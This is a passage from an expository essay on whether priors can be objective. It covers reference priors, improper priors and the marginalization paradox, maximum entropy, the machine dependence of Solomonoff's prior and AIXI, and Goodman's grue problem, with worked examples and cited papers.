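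For a continuous quantity, the missing information is infinite, because stating a real number exactly takes infinitely many digits. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009), in *The formal definition of reference priors*, avoid this problem by comparing two priors at a time, both restricted to the same bounded range of values. They require that, in the limit of large k, no other prior have more expected information than the reference prior.

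In well-behaved models with one parameter, the answer is the Jeffreys prior. After many repetitions the posterior is a narrow bell around the true value, with a width of 1/√(k I(θ)), and the expected information is close to

½ log(k/2πe) + ∫ p(θ) log[√I(θ)/p(θ)] dθ

Only the integral depends on the prior, and it is largest when p(θ) is proportional to √I(θ). The method also covers models to which this argument does not apply. For example, if readings are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and an unknown maximum θ, the posterior never becomes bell-shaped, and the reference prior is 1/θ. For a finite list of hypotheses that all predict different data, the reference prior is uniform, which is the prior Laplace would have chosen.

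When there are several parameters, the statistician has to say which quantity matters. The method first holds that quantity fixed and finds a reference prior for the other parameter. It uses this prior to average the other parameter out of the model, then finds a reference prior for the quantity of interest in what remains. For the normal distribution, this gives a prior proportional to 1/σ if the quantity of interest is the mean, and the same prior if it is the standard deviation. But suppose a researcher wants the ratio μ/σ, which is how many standard deviations the mean lies from zero. Bernardo shows that the prior is then proportional to

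1 / (σ√(σ² + μ²/2))

So a researcher who wants to know both the mean and the ratio has to analyse the same measurements with two different priors.

The choice can matter far more than this. Bernardo describes a question he was asked in the Galápagos Islands. Zoologists examine 225 turtles on an island and find that all of them have a feature that mainland turtles lack. Do all the turtles on the island have it? Suppose the island has 10,000 turtles. If the quantity of interest is the number of turtles with the feature, every number from 0 to 10,000 starts out equally likely, and the probability that all of them have it, given the sample, is 226/10,001, or about 2%. If the quantity of interest is whether all of them have it, "yes" and "no" each start with probability 1/2, and the probability after the sample is over 99%. Bernardo prefers the prior that matches the question. That is reasonable,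 but it makes the zoologists' conclusion depend on how they phrase their question, much as equal weighting depends on how people divide up the possibilities.

*Overall Objective Priors* shows that one prior may not serve for every question about a model, because it can suit each parameter separately and still fail for a combination of them. Suppose there are many unknown means, each measured once with a standard error of 1. A flat prior works well for any single mean. For the average of the squared means, it gives an estimate that is too high by 2, and the posterior distribution narrows around this wrong value as the number of means grows. Measurement error adds 1 to the average squared measurement, and the flat prior adds another 1 when the correct estimate would subtract 1.

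Berger and colleagues suggest adding 1/1,000 of an observation to each of the 1,000 categories, which gives the two observed categories sensible expected shares of about 50% and 25%. Mendoza and Gutiérrez-Peña (2015) object in *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* that the proposed methods for finding such priors still need "a number of arbitrary inputs". Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015) agree in *Rejoinder to Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* that they have no general solution, and write that after many years they no longer expect to find one.

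In *Noninformative Priors and Nuisance Parameters*, Clarke and Wasserman look for a compromise between a prior that suits one parameter and a prior that suits the whole model. They choose the prior that maximizes the missing information about the parameter of interest, minus a penalty for moving away from a standard prior such as Jeffreys's. The analyst has to choose how much weight to give the penalty.

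### Priors with infinite total weight

Many of these priors are improper, meaning their total weight is infinite. Both a flat prior over all real numbers and 1/σ are examples. Statisticians use them because Bayes' rule often turns them into a posterior that adds up to one, but the usual guarantees of probability theory no longer apply.

Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009) discuss a case in which a flat prior is misleading. Let θ be an unknown whole number, and suppose that an observation x is equally likely to be θ/2 (rounded down), 2θ or 2θ + 1. Someone who sees x = 10 knows that θ is 5, 20 or 21. A flat prior over the whole numbers gives each of these a probability of 1/3, so the observer is two-thirds sure that θ is 20 or 21. Whatever x is, the observer is two-thirds sure that θ is 2x or 2x + 1. But θ is one of those two numbers only when x is θ/2 (rounded down), which happens a third of the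 time. Anyone who bet on these probabilities would lose steadily. A prior proportional to 1/θ corrects the mistake.

Sometimes the posterior is improper too. Suppose several laboratories measure the same quantity, and τ is how much their results differ beyond measurement error. The prior 1/τ puts infinite weight near zero, and the measurements can never completely rule out that τ is zero, so the posterior also has infinite weight there. Bernardo (1997) mentions researchers who ran standard software on a problem of this kind and got "nice pictures" of posterior distributions that did not exist.

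Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015) consider keeping the improper prior less dangerous than replacing it, as a precaution, with a very wide prior that integrates to one. The wide prior always gives a posterior, but if the improper prior would not have given a valid one, the answer depends on the width chosen. They expect that a failure with the improper prior will usually be noticed because the computation does not converge. Kass and Wasserman, like Bernardo, warn that the failure may go unnoticed.

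The marginalization paradox, which Philip Dawid, Mervyn Stone and James Zidek published in 1973, was an especially influential problem. One of the simplest examples, from an earlier paper by Stone and Dawid, can be put in terms of light bulbs. A bulb of one brand lasts X hours and a bulb of another brand lasts Y hours. Their lifetimes follow exponential distributions with failure rates θφ and φ, so θ is the ratio between the rates. Alice wants to know θ. She has an ordinary prior π(θ) and, since she knows nothing about φ, she gives it a flat prior over all positive numbers. Writing z for Y/X, her posterior works out, as in *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (2017), to be proportional to

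θπ(θ) / (θ + z)³

The lifetimes have dropped out except for their ratio. Bob shares Alice's prior for θ, but hears only the ratio. Its distribution depends on θ and not on φ, and *Statistics with improper posteriors* (2018) gives Bob's posterior as proportional to

θπ(θ) / (θ + z)²

Alice's conclusion depends only on z, which Bob also knows, yet they disagree. Suppose θ is either 1 or 3, with equal prior probability, and the bulbs last equally long, so z = 1. Alice's probability that θ is 1 is about 73%, and Bob's is about 57%. Bob cannot fix this by choosing another prior for θ, because the prior he needs would depend on z. To match Alice, he would have to double his prior odds on θ = 1 when z is 1, but multiply them by 1.2 when z is 9.

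Kass and Wasserman reproduce a proof that this cannot happen if the whole prior adds up to one. What the paradox means is still contested. Jaynes disputed it in 1980, and Dawid, Stone and Zidek were still criticizing him in 1996. *The marginalization paradox does not imply inconsistency for improper priors* argues for the claim in its title. *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* says the mistake is the step from "Alice's posterior depends only on z" to "this is the posterior given z". That step is valid for ordinary probabilities, but with Alice's flat prior every range of values of z has infinite weight, so a posterior given z alone is not defined.

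This explains the disagreement, but Alice still has to choose a prior for φ. If she uses 1/φ instead of a flat prior, she and Bob agree. Bernardo says that Dawid, Stone and Zidek established that no single "noninformative" prior can be right for every question about a model. Reference priors avoid the paradox because they depend on the question being asked.

### Maximum entropy

Jaynes's method needs no model of how data arise, only a list of possibilities and some facts about them, usually averages. The entropy that it maximizes, for probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, is

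H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Suppose the only fact is that a quantity with the value xᵢ in case i has the average m. To maximize H while keeping Σpᵢ = 1 and Σpᵢxᵢ = m, one adds a multiple of each condition to H and sets the derivative with respect to every pᵢ to zero. This gives

−log pᵢ − 1 − α − λxᵢ = 0, and so pᵢ = C × exp(−λxᵢ)

where C makes the probabilities add up to one and λ takes whatever value makes the average equal m. Each further average adds another term to the exponent.

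Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* quotes an example from Jaynes's 1962 lectures. Someone tosses a die many times and reports only that the average number of spots was 4.5, whereas a fair die would average 3.5. The task is to assign probabilities to the next toss. The maximum entropy distribution has an exponential form, so each additional spot multiplies a face's probability by the same factor, which must be about 1.449 to give an average of 4.5.

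| Spots | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5.4% | 7.9% | 11.4% | 16.5% | 24.0% | 34.7% |

Many other distributions also average 4.5, such as that of a die that shows only fours and fives, equally often. One argument for preferring the distribution in the table is that almost all long sequences of tosses that average 4.5 have frequencies close to it. But this argument treats every sequence as equally likely, so it again relies on Laplace's principle, applied to sequences.

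The method also inherits the principle's dependence on how people divide up the possibilities. Red gets a probability of 1/2 if the list is "red or not red", and 1/3 if it is "red, blue or green". Kass and Wasserman describe a case with a die in which neither list looks contrived. A person looking at a die on a table usually sees the top and one or two side faces. Suppose the person records the number on top and whether the visible side spots add up to less than, the same as or more than that number. Only 14 combinations can occur. A one on top allows only one combination, because the sides always add up to more, but a six allows three. With no other information, maximum entropy gives each combination a probability of 1/14, which makes a six three times as likely as a one. If the person had recorded only the top face, the two would have been equally likely.

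For continuous quantities, the sum in the entropy becomes an integral, and its value changes when somebody switches from length to volume. The standard remedy is to measure entropy relative to a base measure m(x), which says how much weight each region has to begin with:

H = −∫ p(x) log[p(x)/m(x)] dx

This version does not depend on the parameterization, provided that m(x) changes along with p(x). But if there are no facts to take into account, the distribution that maximizes it is m(x) itself. Kass and Wasserman call the solution "rather circular", because choosing the base measure m(x) is almost as hard as choosing a prior. Jaynes proposed choosing m(x) by symmetry, as he did for the straws. Bernardo shows that the reference prior can also serve as the base measure. When scientists agree on certain averages, the reference prior that respects them is usually the original reference prior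 multiplied by an exponential factor like the one above, so it still depends on everything the original did.

### Is maximum entropy the only consistent method?

In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson argued for maximum entropy without appealing to ignorance. Their learner has a starting distribution and receives new facts in the form of averages. They required the learner's method to give a single answer, and the same answer in any coordinates. If the learner has separate facts about two independent systems, handling the systems one at a time or together should give the same result. The same should hold for treating separate groups of possibilities individually or together when the facts concern each group separately. Shore and Johnson showed that the only method that meets these requirements is to choose the distribution that fits the new facts and has the highest entropy relative to the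 starting distribution. If the starting distribution is uniform, this is ordinary maximum entropy.

Their result gives a learner a rule for moving from one distribution to another. It takes the starting distribution as given, so it does not show that a uniform starting distribution is neutral.

Bayes' rule is also a way to update a distribution, and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld pointed out that it can conflict with maximum entropy. Kass and Wasserman retell his example, in which a learner knows that the expected number of spots on a die toss is 3.5. Maximum entropy gives each face a probability of 1/6. The learner then finds out that the toss came up odd. Bayes' rule gives one, three and five a probability of 1/3 each. But if the learner treats "the toss was odd" as another constraint and maximizes entropy again, keeping the average at 3.5, the probabilities are 0.22, 0.32 and 0.47.

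A defender can reply that the average of 3.5 described the toss before anyone had looked at it, so the learner should have dropped that average on hearing that the result was odd. That seems right, but the learner then has to decide which facts still hold, and the method does not help with that.

Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony raised a deeper problem in 1971. Suppose the learner treats "the average is 4.5" as an event and asks how probable it was beforehand. By the rules of probability, the learner's present probability for any outcome must equal the average of the probabilities it would have after each possible piece of news, weighted by how probable that news is. Before any news, the chance that the die shows a one or a six is 1/3. If the news is that the average is 4.5, maximum entropy raises that chance to about 40%. Every average except 3.5 raises it above 1/3, because tilting the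 probabilities towards one end adds more to that end than it takes from the other. The probabilities after the news can therefore average 1/3 only if the learner was certain from the start that the news would be 3.5. So a learner who did not know what the average would be cannot obey both maximum entropy and Bayes' rule.

Using maximum entropy only to set up a prior, and Bayes' rule for everything after that, avoids the conflict in practice. But someone must then decide which information belongs in the prior and which counts as evidence.

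### Benchmarks in place of ignorance

Most defenders of these rules no longer claim that the resulting priors express ignorance. Kass and Wasserman found in 1996 that hardly anyone in the recent literature still argued on logical grounds that a particular prior was truly noninformative. They compare such priors to the default settings of a computer program, which people use when they don't know enough to choose something better. A statistician might also use one as a good enough approximation to any reasonable opinion.

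On this view, we can judge a prior by how well it performs. Suppose a statistician repeatedly calculates ranges that have a 95% posterior probability of containing the true value. Ideally, about 95% of them would contain it, whatever that value is. Kass and Wasserman report a 1963 result by Welch and Peers for models with one parameter and n observations. For one-sided ranges, the gap between the stated and actual percentages generally shrinks at the rate 1/√n, but with the Jeffreys prior it shrinks at the rate 1/n. A statistician can benefit from this advantage without believing that the prior describes ignorance.

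Bernardo also proposes that a scientist publish two posteriors, one from personal opinion and one from the reference prior, so that readers can see how much the opinion contributed. If the two are close, the data largely determine the answer, but if they differ, the comparison does not show which is right.

Kass and Wasserman conclude that Jeffreys's rules and their variants are reasonable choices when there is plenty of data, but that trusting any default is dangerous when there are few observations relative to the number of parameters. Default priors are therefore most trustworthy when there is enough data that the prior has little effect on the result. The coin example illustrates the first case, and the 1,000 categories illustrate the second.

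### What each rule needs

Jeffreys's rule needs a complete statistical model, including a plan for collecting the data, and the distribution of the data must depend on every parameter. Suppose one parameter of the cow classifier affects only how it labels cows on tarmac. If the developer plans to photograph cows only on grass, the Fisher information for that parameter is zero at every value, and the rule gives no prior for it. If the plan also includes cows on tarmac, the rule can give one, but then the photographs would also provide evidence about the parameter.

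A reference prior needs the same model and plan, and a choice of the quantity of interest. If the model has other parameters, the analyst may also have to rank them by importance, because different rankings generally give different priors.

Maximum entropy needs a list of possibilities or a base measure, and a set of constraints. It is the only one of these methods that doesn't need a model of the data, so a developer could apply it directly to all the possible rules for labelling photographs. Without constraints, the result is the equal weighting that makes learning impossible. If the developer required the rule's description to have a certain average length, the weight of each rule would fall exponentially with the length of its description, and the prior would depend on the language in which the developer measured that length.

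## How much does a prior based on program length depend on the machine?

Solomonoff published his prior based on program length in 1964. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) calls the prior "completely objective" and argues that it solves the problem of induction. But program length depends on the programming language, so anyone who defends the prior has to show that the choice of language does little harm.

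### Programs as descriptions

A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of rules. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can produce the same output as any other Turing machine when given a description of that machine and its input. A laptop running Python would be universal if its memory had no limit. There are infinitely many universal machines, because a machine's description can be written as a string of bits in infinitely many ways.

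The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine U, the reference machine, print x:

K_U(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

A thousand nines in a row have low complexity in any familiar language, since a short loop prints them. A thousand digits from a lottery machine almost certainly have no description much shorter than the digits. The phrase "a random thousand-digit number" is short, but it doesn't count as a description of those digits because it fits many other numbers too.

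To get from complexity to a prior, imagine feeding U random bits and tossing a fair coin for each one. Solomonoff's prior for x is the chance that the output begins with x. A given program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n), so

M_U(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p))

where the sum runs over the programs that make U's output begin with x, leaving out any that would still do so without their last bits. Each additional bit halves a program's weight. To predict the next bit after x, the learner divides the weight of x followed by a one by the weight of x. (Some programs stop printing but never halt, so the weights of the possible continuations can add up to less than the weight of x. The usual remedy is to rescale them.)

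The prior can also be defined over hypotheses that only assign probabilities to the data, with weight 2^(−K) for a hypothesis of complexity K. This version agrees with the one defined over programs to within a constant factor. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) adds that, once a learner has seen x, the programs at least k bits longer than the shortest one have a total posterior probability of at most a constant times 2^(−k). Both constants depend on the machine.

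Rathmanner and Hutter think the coin tosses justify Occam's razor. If all very long strings of bits are equally likely as inputs, a fraction 2^(−n) of them begin with any given n-bit program, so shorter programs get more weight without any assumption that simplicity is more likely. This applies Laplace's principle to the inputs of a machine. It has the same weakness as with the cubes, because equal weights on one machine's inputs generally lead to different predictions from equal weights on another's.

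### Translating between machines

The main defence is the invariance theorem, which has a short proof. Let V be another universal machine, and suppose that a translator of c bits lets U run V's programs. When U reads the translator followed by a program p, it does whatever V would do with p. If p is V's shortest program for x, then the translator followed by p is a program for x on U, so

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

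A translator in the other direction gives the same inequality with U and V exchanged. If neither translator is longer than c bits, the two complexities differ by at most c for every string.

The same reasoning works for the priors. Random bits begin with the translator with probability 2^(−c), and after that U behaves like V with random input. Hence

M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) × M_V(x)

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) states this inequality for any machine, universal or not, replacing V with that machine and c with the length of its description. The factor can be larger for the weights of hypotheses. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), which studies trained predictors that approximate Solomonoff's method, puts it at up to 4^c, because rescaling each prior to add up to one can contribute another factor of 2^c.

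The theorem does not cover every universal machine. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) mentions one that reads only rows of ones, where the number of ones encodes the program. On such a machine, a 20-bit program can need about a million symbols, and no fixed translator can make up the difference. For ordinary languages such as LISP and Python, the constant may be large but, according to the notes, is irrelevant for long enough strings. Researchers in the field therefore treat the choice of machine as mostly unimportant. They prove only theorems that hold for all the machines in question, as *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains, and give probabilities only up to a constant factor.

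### What a thousand bits can do

Suppose c is 1,000 bits, which is 125 characters of text. A learner's loss on each observation can be measured as log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to that observation. Its total loss over a sequence x is then log₂(1/M(x)), so by the inequality above, a learner that uses U loses at most 1,000 bits more than one that uses V, however long the sequence is. Over a million observations, the difference averages at most a thousandth of a bit per observation.

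The theorem also limits the number of mistakes. If a learner always predicts the bit it gives the higher probability, then each time it is wrong it gave the actual bit a probability of 1/2 or less, which adds at least one bit to its total log loss. So if V has a 5,000-bit program that generates the sequence, a learner using U makes at most 6,000 mistakes, even if the sequence never ends.

Changing the machine could greatly change the odds between two hypotheses. Shortening a hypothesis by 1,000 bits multiplies its prior weight by 2^1,000, which is about 1 followed by 301 zeros. If a change of machine made one hypothesis 1,000 bits shorter and another 1,000 bits longer, it would multiply the odds in favor of the first by 2^2,000.

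The odds can change this much with little harm to the predictions because evidence soon corrects the odds if the two hypotheses predict different things. A photograph of a cow on tarmac favours the animal rule over the grass rule by 99 to 1, or about 6.6 bits, so 151 such photographs offset 1,000 bits. That isn't many for a classifier trained on thousands of photographs. If the hypotheses predict the same things, the odds between them don't affect the score, and the theorem doesn't limit how long a lopsided ratio can last.

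### Every prior is a simplicity prior in some language

Saying that simpler hypotheses deserve more weight doesn't rule out any prior until we also choose a language for describing them. Suppose four hypotheses have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and we give them the descriptions 0, 10, 110 and 111. No description is the beginning of another, and random bits produce each one with exactly the right probability. The same method works for any prior over a list of hypotheses. A hypothesis with probability p gets a description of log₂(1/p) bits, rounded up to a whole number, and the result is called a Shannon-Fano code. Equal weights on eight hypotheses correspond to a language in which every description has three bits. A developer who expects classifiers to learn about grass can use a language in which the grass rule takes one bit.

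Requiring the language to be universal hardly narrows the choice of prior. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that putting 99.9% of the weight on any computable hypothesis and spreading the other 0.1% according to a universal prior yields another universal prior. The new prior's prediction loss exceeds the original's by at most 10 bits. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), which proves a related theorem, concludes that if some class of machines is especially suitable for induction, it cannot be one that allows arbitrary weights.

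The probabilities in any prior must sum to one, so at most 100 hypotheses can have a probability of 1% or more, and at most a million can have a probability of one in a million or more. On an infinite list, the probabilities must therefore eventually become tiny, and in that sense every prior favours hypotheses with short descriptions over nearly all those with long ones. But this does not constrain the order of the first billion hypotheses, which probably include all those that anyone will ever consider.

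### Convergence and its limits

With enough data, learners who use different machines come to agree. Neth (2022) explains in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that each Solomonoff prior is at least a constant fraction of every other, so an event that has probability zero under one has probability zero under all of them. Given this, a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins on the merging of opinions implies that the largest difference between the learners' probabilities for any future event almost certainly shrinks to zero as they see more of the same data. If a computable process generates the data, the learners also converge on the true probabilities.

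Before that happens, they can disagree about the simplest patterns. After ten zeros in a row, most people expect another zero, and in Python a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. Neth points out that on a "gruesome" machine, the program that switches to ones is shorter. The word refers to "grue", a colour invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed.

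It is easy to build a machine that favours a grue-like pattern. Suppose that on an ordinary machine U, the shortest program for endless zeros is 20 bits long, and the shortest for ten zeros followed by endless ones is 40. A second machine, V, prints ten zeros and then ones forever if its first input bit is 0. If the first bit is 1, V runs the rest of the input as U would. V is universal, and it needs a translator of only one bit to run U's programs. After ten zeros, the odds between the two patterns on U are 2^20 to one, or about a million to one, that the next bit is a zero. On V, endless zeros take 21 bits and the rival pattern takes one, so the odds are about a million to one that the next bit is a one.

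If the eleventh bit is a zero, the learner using V has made one mistake, and from then on it agrees exactly with the learner using U. But someone could just as easily build a machine that switches after a thousand zeros, or a million. Rathmanner and Hutter accept that for any short sequence and any continuation of it, some machine predicts that continuation.

Convergence can be slow on ordinary machines too. After n ones in a row, Solomonoff's prior gives a zero a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)), so a zero is more likely when n is easier to describe. Rathmanner and Hutter note that a zero is therefore more likely after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093. They defend this as reasonable caution about simple numbers, which often matter in nature. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, adds that on a predictable sequence, the probability still given to wrong symbols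 shrinks more slowly than any computable function. He writes that the constant can be large enough to rule out any finite-time guarantee that holds on all machines.

### Neth's dilemma

Nobody can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly. Finding the shortest program for a string requires knowing whether any shorter program would eventually print it, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever print anything more. People usually approximate the prior instead, for instance by stopping the search after a fixed time. Rathmanner and Hutter compare this to chess, where searching every possible game would give perfect play but is infeasible, and programs that search a small part of the tree still beat world champions.

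Neth argues that this response undermines the appeal to convergence, using a construction that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any prior that a computer can calculate, we can build an endless sequence that starts with a zero and in which each later bit is the one the prior makes less likely, given the bits so far. The sequence is computable because the prior is, but the prior never gives the next bit a probability above 1/2, so it gives the whole sequence a probability of zero. Unlike Solomonoff's prior, every computable prior therefore rules out some computable sequence.

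Two approximations may rule out different patterns, and then the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins does not apply. Neth cites a 2018 result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one prior gives positive probability to something the other rules out, the first prior must also give positive probability to the two learners ending up in maximal disagreement as they see the same evidence. So a defender of Solomonoff's method cannot have both guaranteed convergence and a prior that somebody can use.

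One response would be to accept only approximations that rule out the same patterns. But this excludes some computable patterns before any data come in, which Solomonoff's prior was designed to avoid. Another is to say that the learner has the uncomputable prior and uses approximations only to work out what that prior implies. Neth doubts that any physical system could have such a prior.

The argument shows that the general theorem cannot guarantee that two approximations agree on every sequence that anyone encounters. They may well do so, and the argument does not show that approximations usually diverge. *Pushout Attachments and Conditional Complexity of Executable Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about choosing a hypothesis from finite data. A procedure that people can run has to fix a machine, or at least a code, and the invariance theorem does not determine which one.

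### Machines that make an agent behave arbitrarily

The choice of machine matters even more when the learner also acts. AIXI is an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It has a universal prior over environments, which are programs that take in the agent's actions and return observations and rewards. It chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward. Leike and Hutter show that no invariance theorem can hold for AIXI, because a badly chosen machine can make it do almost anything.

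In one construction, AIXI maximizes reward over only its first m actions, each of which is 0 or 1. The bad machine treats the first m bits of every program as a key. Wherever the key has a 1, the machine flips the corresponding action before passing it to the rest of the program, which runs on an ordinary machine. All keys are equally likely, so AIXI expects the same rewards whatever it does, and every policy is optimal. Ordinary programs can run on this machine with an m-bit translator, which is a key of m zeros.

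The other construction makes AIXI follow any computable policy (a rule for choosing actions), however foolish. Each environment gets a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows the policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. In the version in Leike's thesis, the twins might get 99% of the weight and the original environments 1%. On a scale from 0 to 1, departing from the policy then has an expected reward of at most 0.01, since it earns nothing in the twins. As long as AIXI expects more than 0.01 from the policy, it will never depart from it. For example, if the task is to predict bits and the policy gets only one in three right, AIXI does worse than random guessing.

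The translator that runs ordinary programs on this machine needs only 7 bits, which is log₂(100) rounded up. Translating the other way takes about as many bits as describing the ordinary machine, the policy and the threshold of 0.01, which is not many if the policy is "do nothing". As a predictor, the bad prior loses at most 7 bits compared with the ordinary one. A small constant in the invariance theorem therefore does not protect against bad decisions.

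Experience does not correct the agent either. While it follows the policy, each environment and its twin produce the same observations, so their relative odds never change. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, but not those of the actions it avoids.

An agent that is made to explore can overcome the effects of a badly chosen machine. Leike proves that Thompson sampling approaches the best achievable reward on average, whatever the machine. In this method, the agent repeatedly picks an environment at random from its posterior and acts for a while as if it were the true one. But some environments contain traps, and an agent that explores enough to get this guarantee will eventually walk into them.

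Leike's thesis also gives a case in which the translator between machines is zero bits long. One computable approximation to AIXI follows only programs that it can prove do not overstate their expected reward. Leike modifies the reference machine so that it also searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and would report an impossibly high reward if it found one. Assuming that arithmetic is consistent, the modified machine gives the same outputs as before. But arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the agent can never prove that any program does not overstate its reward, and it has none to follow.

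### Long sequences and prior knowledge

In reply to the charge that Solomonoff's prior depends on the machine, Rathmanner and Hutter argue that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences. They add that real learners rarely start with a short sequence, because they already know a great deal. Someone who wants to predict how a sequence x continues can put everything they know, y, in front of it and predict how the combined sequence continues. If y contains all of science, the combined sequence is very long. Alternatively, the learner can measure the length of each hypothesis given y, so that a hypothesis that reuses parts of y becomes short.

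They illustrate the value of experience with a million-bit image that repeats forever. A learner may make up to about a million errors while predicting the first copy. After that, the rest of the sequence has a very short description ("repeat that"), and the learner will make very few errors.

They also argue that nobody would choose a machine like V without a reason to favour its special string, and that natural machines have short translators between them. The next section examines attempts to say which machines are natural. Ebtekar and colleagues would settle for a convention in which everyone agrees on one reference machine. People could still write programs in their favourite languages and count the interpreter as part of what they already know. The constants in the theorems would stay small, provided the agreed machine has short interpreters for the machines the proofs use.

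### Does convergence settle ambiguous data?

Suppose two developers apply Solomonoff's method to the photographs of cows on grass, using different machines. The grass rule is 10 bits shorter than the animal rule on the first machine and 10 bits longer on the second. If we consider only these two rules, the learner on the first machine starts with odds of about 1,000 to 1 for the grass rule, and the learner on the second starts with the same odds for the animal rule. As before, the training photographs do not change these odds.

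This is consistent with the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins. After many photographs, both learners may think there is only a one in a million chance that a cow on tarmac will ever appear. If one does, the first learner gives the label "cow" a probability of about 1% and the second about 99%. Their probabilities that a cow on tarmac will appear and have the label "cow" therefore differ by less than one in a million. As the learners see more grass and become surer that tarmac will never appear, that difference shrinks to zero, as the theorem requires. But the 1% and the 99% don't change, and they matter when a vehicle with the classifier drives onto a road.

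Rathmanner and Hutter's own bound on future errors allows for this. It depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe the true process given the data so far. That number is small if the future resembles the past, as with the repeated image, but it can be almost as large as it was before the learner saw any data if the future is very different.

Prior knowledge can help by making the animal rule shorter to state, and so more probable. A zoology textbook that describes cows by their anatomy and mentions that they wander onto roads might shorten the rule a great deal. A longer sequence does not help by itself, since a billion more photographs of cows in meadows would add far more length than the textbook but leave the odds between the two rules unchanged.

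## Is there a natural language for measuring simplicity?

Anyone can make a favourite hypothesis short by choosing a suitable language, so a simplicity prior is only as neutral as the language used to measure length. Still, some languages seem more natural than others. Python, for example, seems a fairer way to measure simplicity than a machine built to print ten zeros and then ones. Philosophers were arguing about how to justify that impression before computer scientists faced the same question about machines.

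### Green and grue

Goodman presented the problem in the 1950s with an example about emeralds. Every emerald examined so far is green, and we expect the next one to be green too. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before midnight tonight and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue. If that pattern continues, an emerald first examined tomorrow will be grue, and therefore blue.

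"All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the observations equally well, so the observations don't change the odds between them. Grue seems contrived because its definition mentions a time, but whether a definition has to mention a time depends on the language. Suppose some people grow up with the word "grue" and its partner "bleen", which applies to things that are blue if examined before midnight and green otherwise. They would have to define our word "green" as "grue if examined before midnight, and bleen otherwise". In their language, "all emeralds are grue" is the short hypothesis, and ours needs a clause about midnight. Similarly, on the machines that Neth calls gruesome, grue-like hypotheses have shorter programs than ordinary ones.

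Goodman answered that we should project green into the future rather than grue because people have relied on the word "green" in a great many predictions and on "grue" in almost none. This describes our habits well, but it makes good reasoning depend on the history of a language, and a word's long use can mislead us. Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, gives the example of a chemist in the late eighteenth century, when Lavoisier had just introduced the word "oxygen" in a theory meant to replace phlogiston theory. "Phlogiston" had been in use for longer, but that was no reason to expect it to appear in the laws of chemistry.

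In 1983 the philosopher David Lewis argued that some properties are natural, meaning that things which share them really are alike, whatever words people have for them. If he was right, we could measure simplicity in a language whose basic words stand for natural properties, but we would have to find out which properties those are.

### What evidence cannot do alone

A theorem of Titelbaum's makes this difficult. It concerns rules for deciding which of two hypotheses some evidence favours. Such a rule should sometimes favour one hypothesis even when logic alone does not settle the matter. If the rule treats all properties alike, it should also favour neither hypothesis whenever swapping some predicates turns each hypothesis into the other and leaves the evidence unchanged. Titelbaum proved that no rule can meet both conditions.

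The emerald example shows how the proof works. Suppose every emerald is either green or blue. An emerald examined before midnight is then both green and grue, or neither, while any other emerald is exactly one of the two. We can therefore describe everything with "green" and "grue", without the word "examined". The evidence is that all the emeralds so far are both green and grue, and that the next one will be exactly one of the two. Swapping the two words leaves this evidence unchanged, but it turns "the next emerald is green" into "the next emerald is grue". A rule that treats all properties alike therefore supports both predictions equally.

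Titelbaum's proof constructs a suitable language for any evidence and any two hypotheses that have no special logical connection to it or to each other. The languages are finite, so the result, unlike the cube factory, does not depend on continuous quantities. A rule can avoid the problem by accepting only descriptions in an approved language, but then what it favours depends on which language is approved. In one of Titelbaum's examples, a rule favours whichever hypothesis affirms more predicates, so it favours open doors if the language has a basic word for "open" and closed doors if it has one for "closed" instead.

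The theorem leaves open whether natural properties exist, but it shows that nobody can find them from evidence without already favouring some properties over others. Titelbaum argues that we can't escape this requirement by starting with a rough list of natural properties and some opinions about what evidence supports, then adjusting each to fit the other. If the result depends on where we start, the procedure has not found an objective answer. If every starting point leads to the same result, the procedure itself must treat green and grue differently.

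Titelbaum cannot rule out that we can tell by reason alone which properties are natural, but he points out that our intuitions about contrived predicates are unreliable. A predicate whose meaning shifts with time or place can still be useful. "At home" picked out three different places during Titelbaum's years as a graduate student, but it still predicted well where to find him at the end of the day. Such a shift can also seem natural, as it did to the followers of Aristotle, who held for centuries that natural motion is straight below the moon and circular above it. Titelbaum would rather give up the idea that evidence favours hypotheses objectively, and let what it favours depend partly on the person who has it.

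A learner that draws conclusions beyond what its evidence logically implies therefore can't have a prior that is independent of language. A defender of a neutral prior could reject languages that contain "grue" as improper. That may well be sensible, but it is a preference adopted before seeing the evidence, and not every learner has to share it.

### Machines that emulate one another

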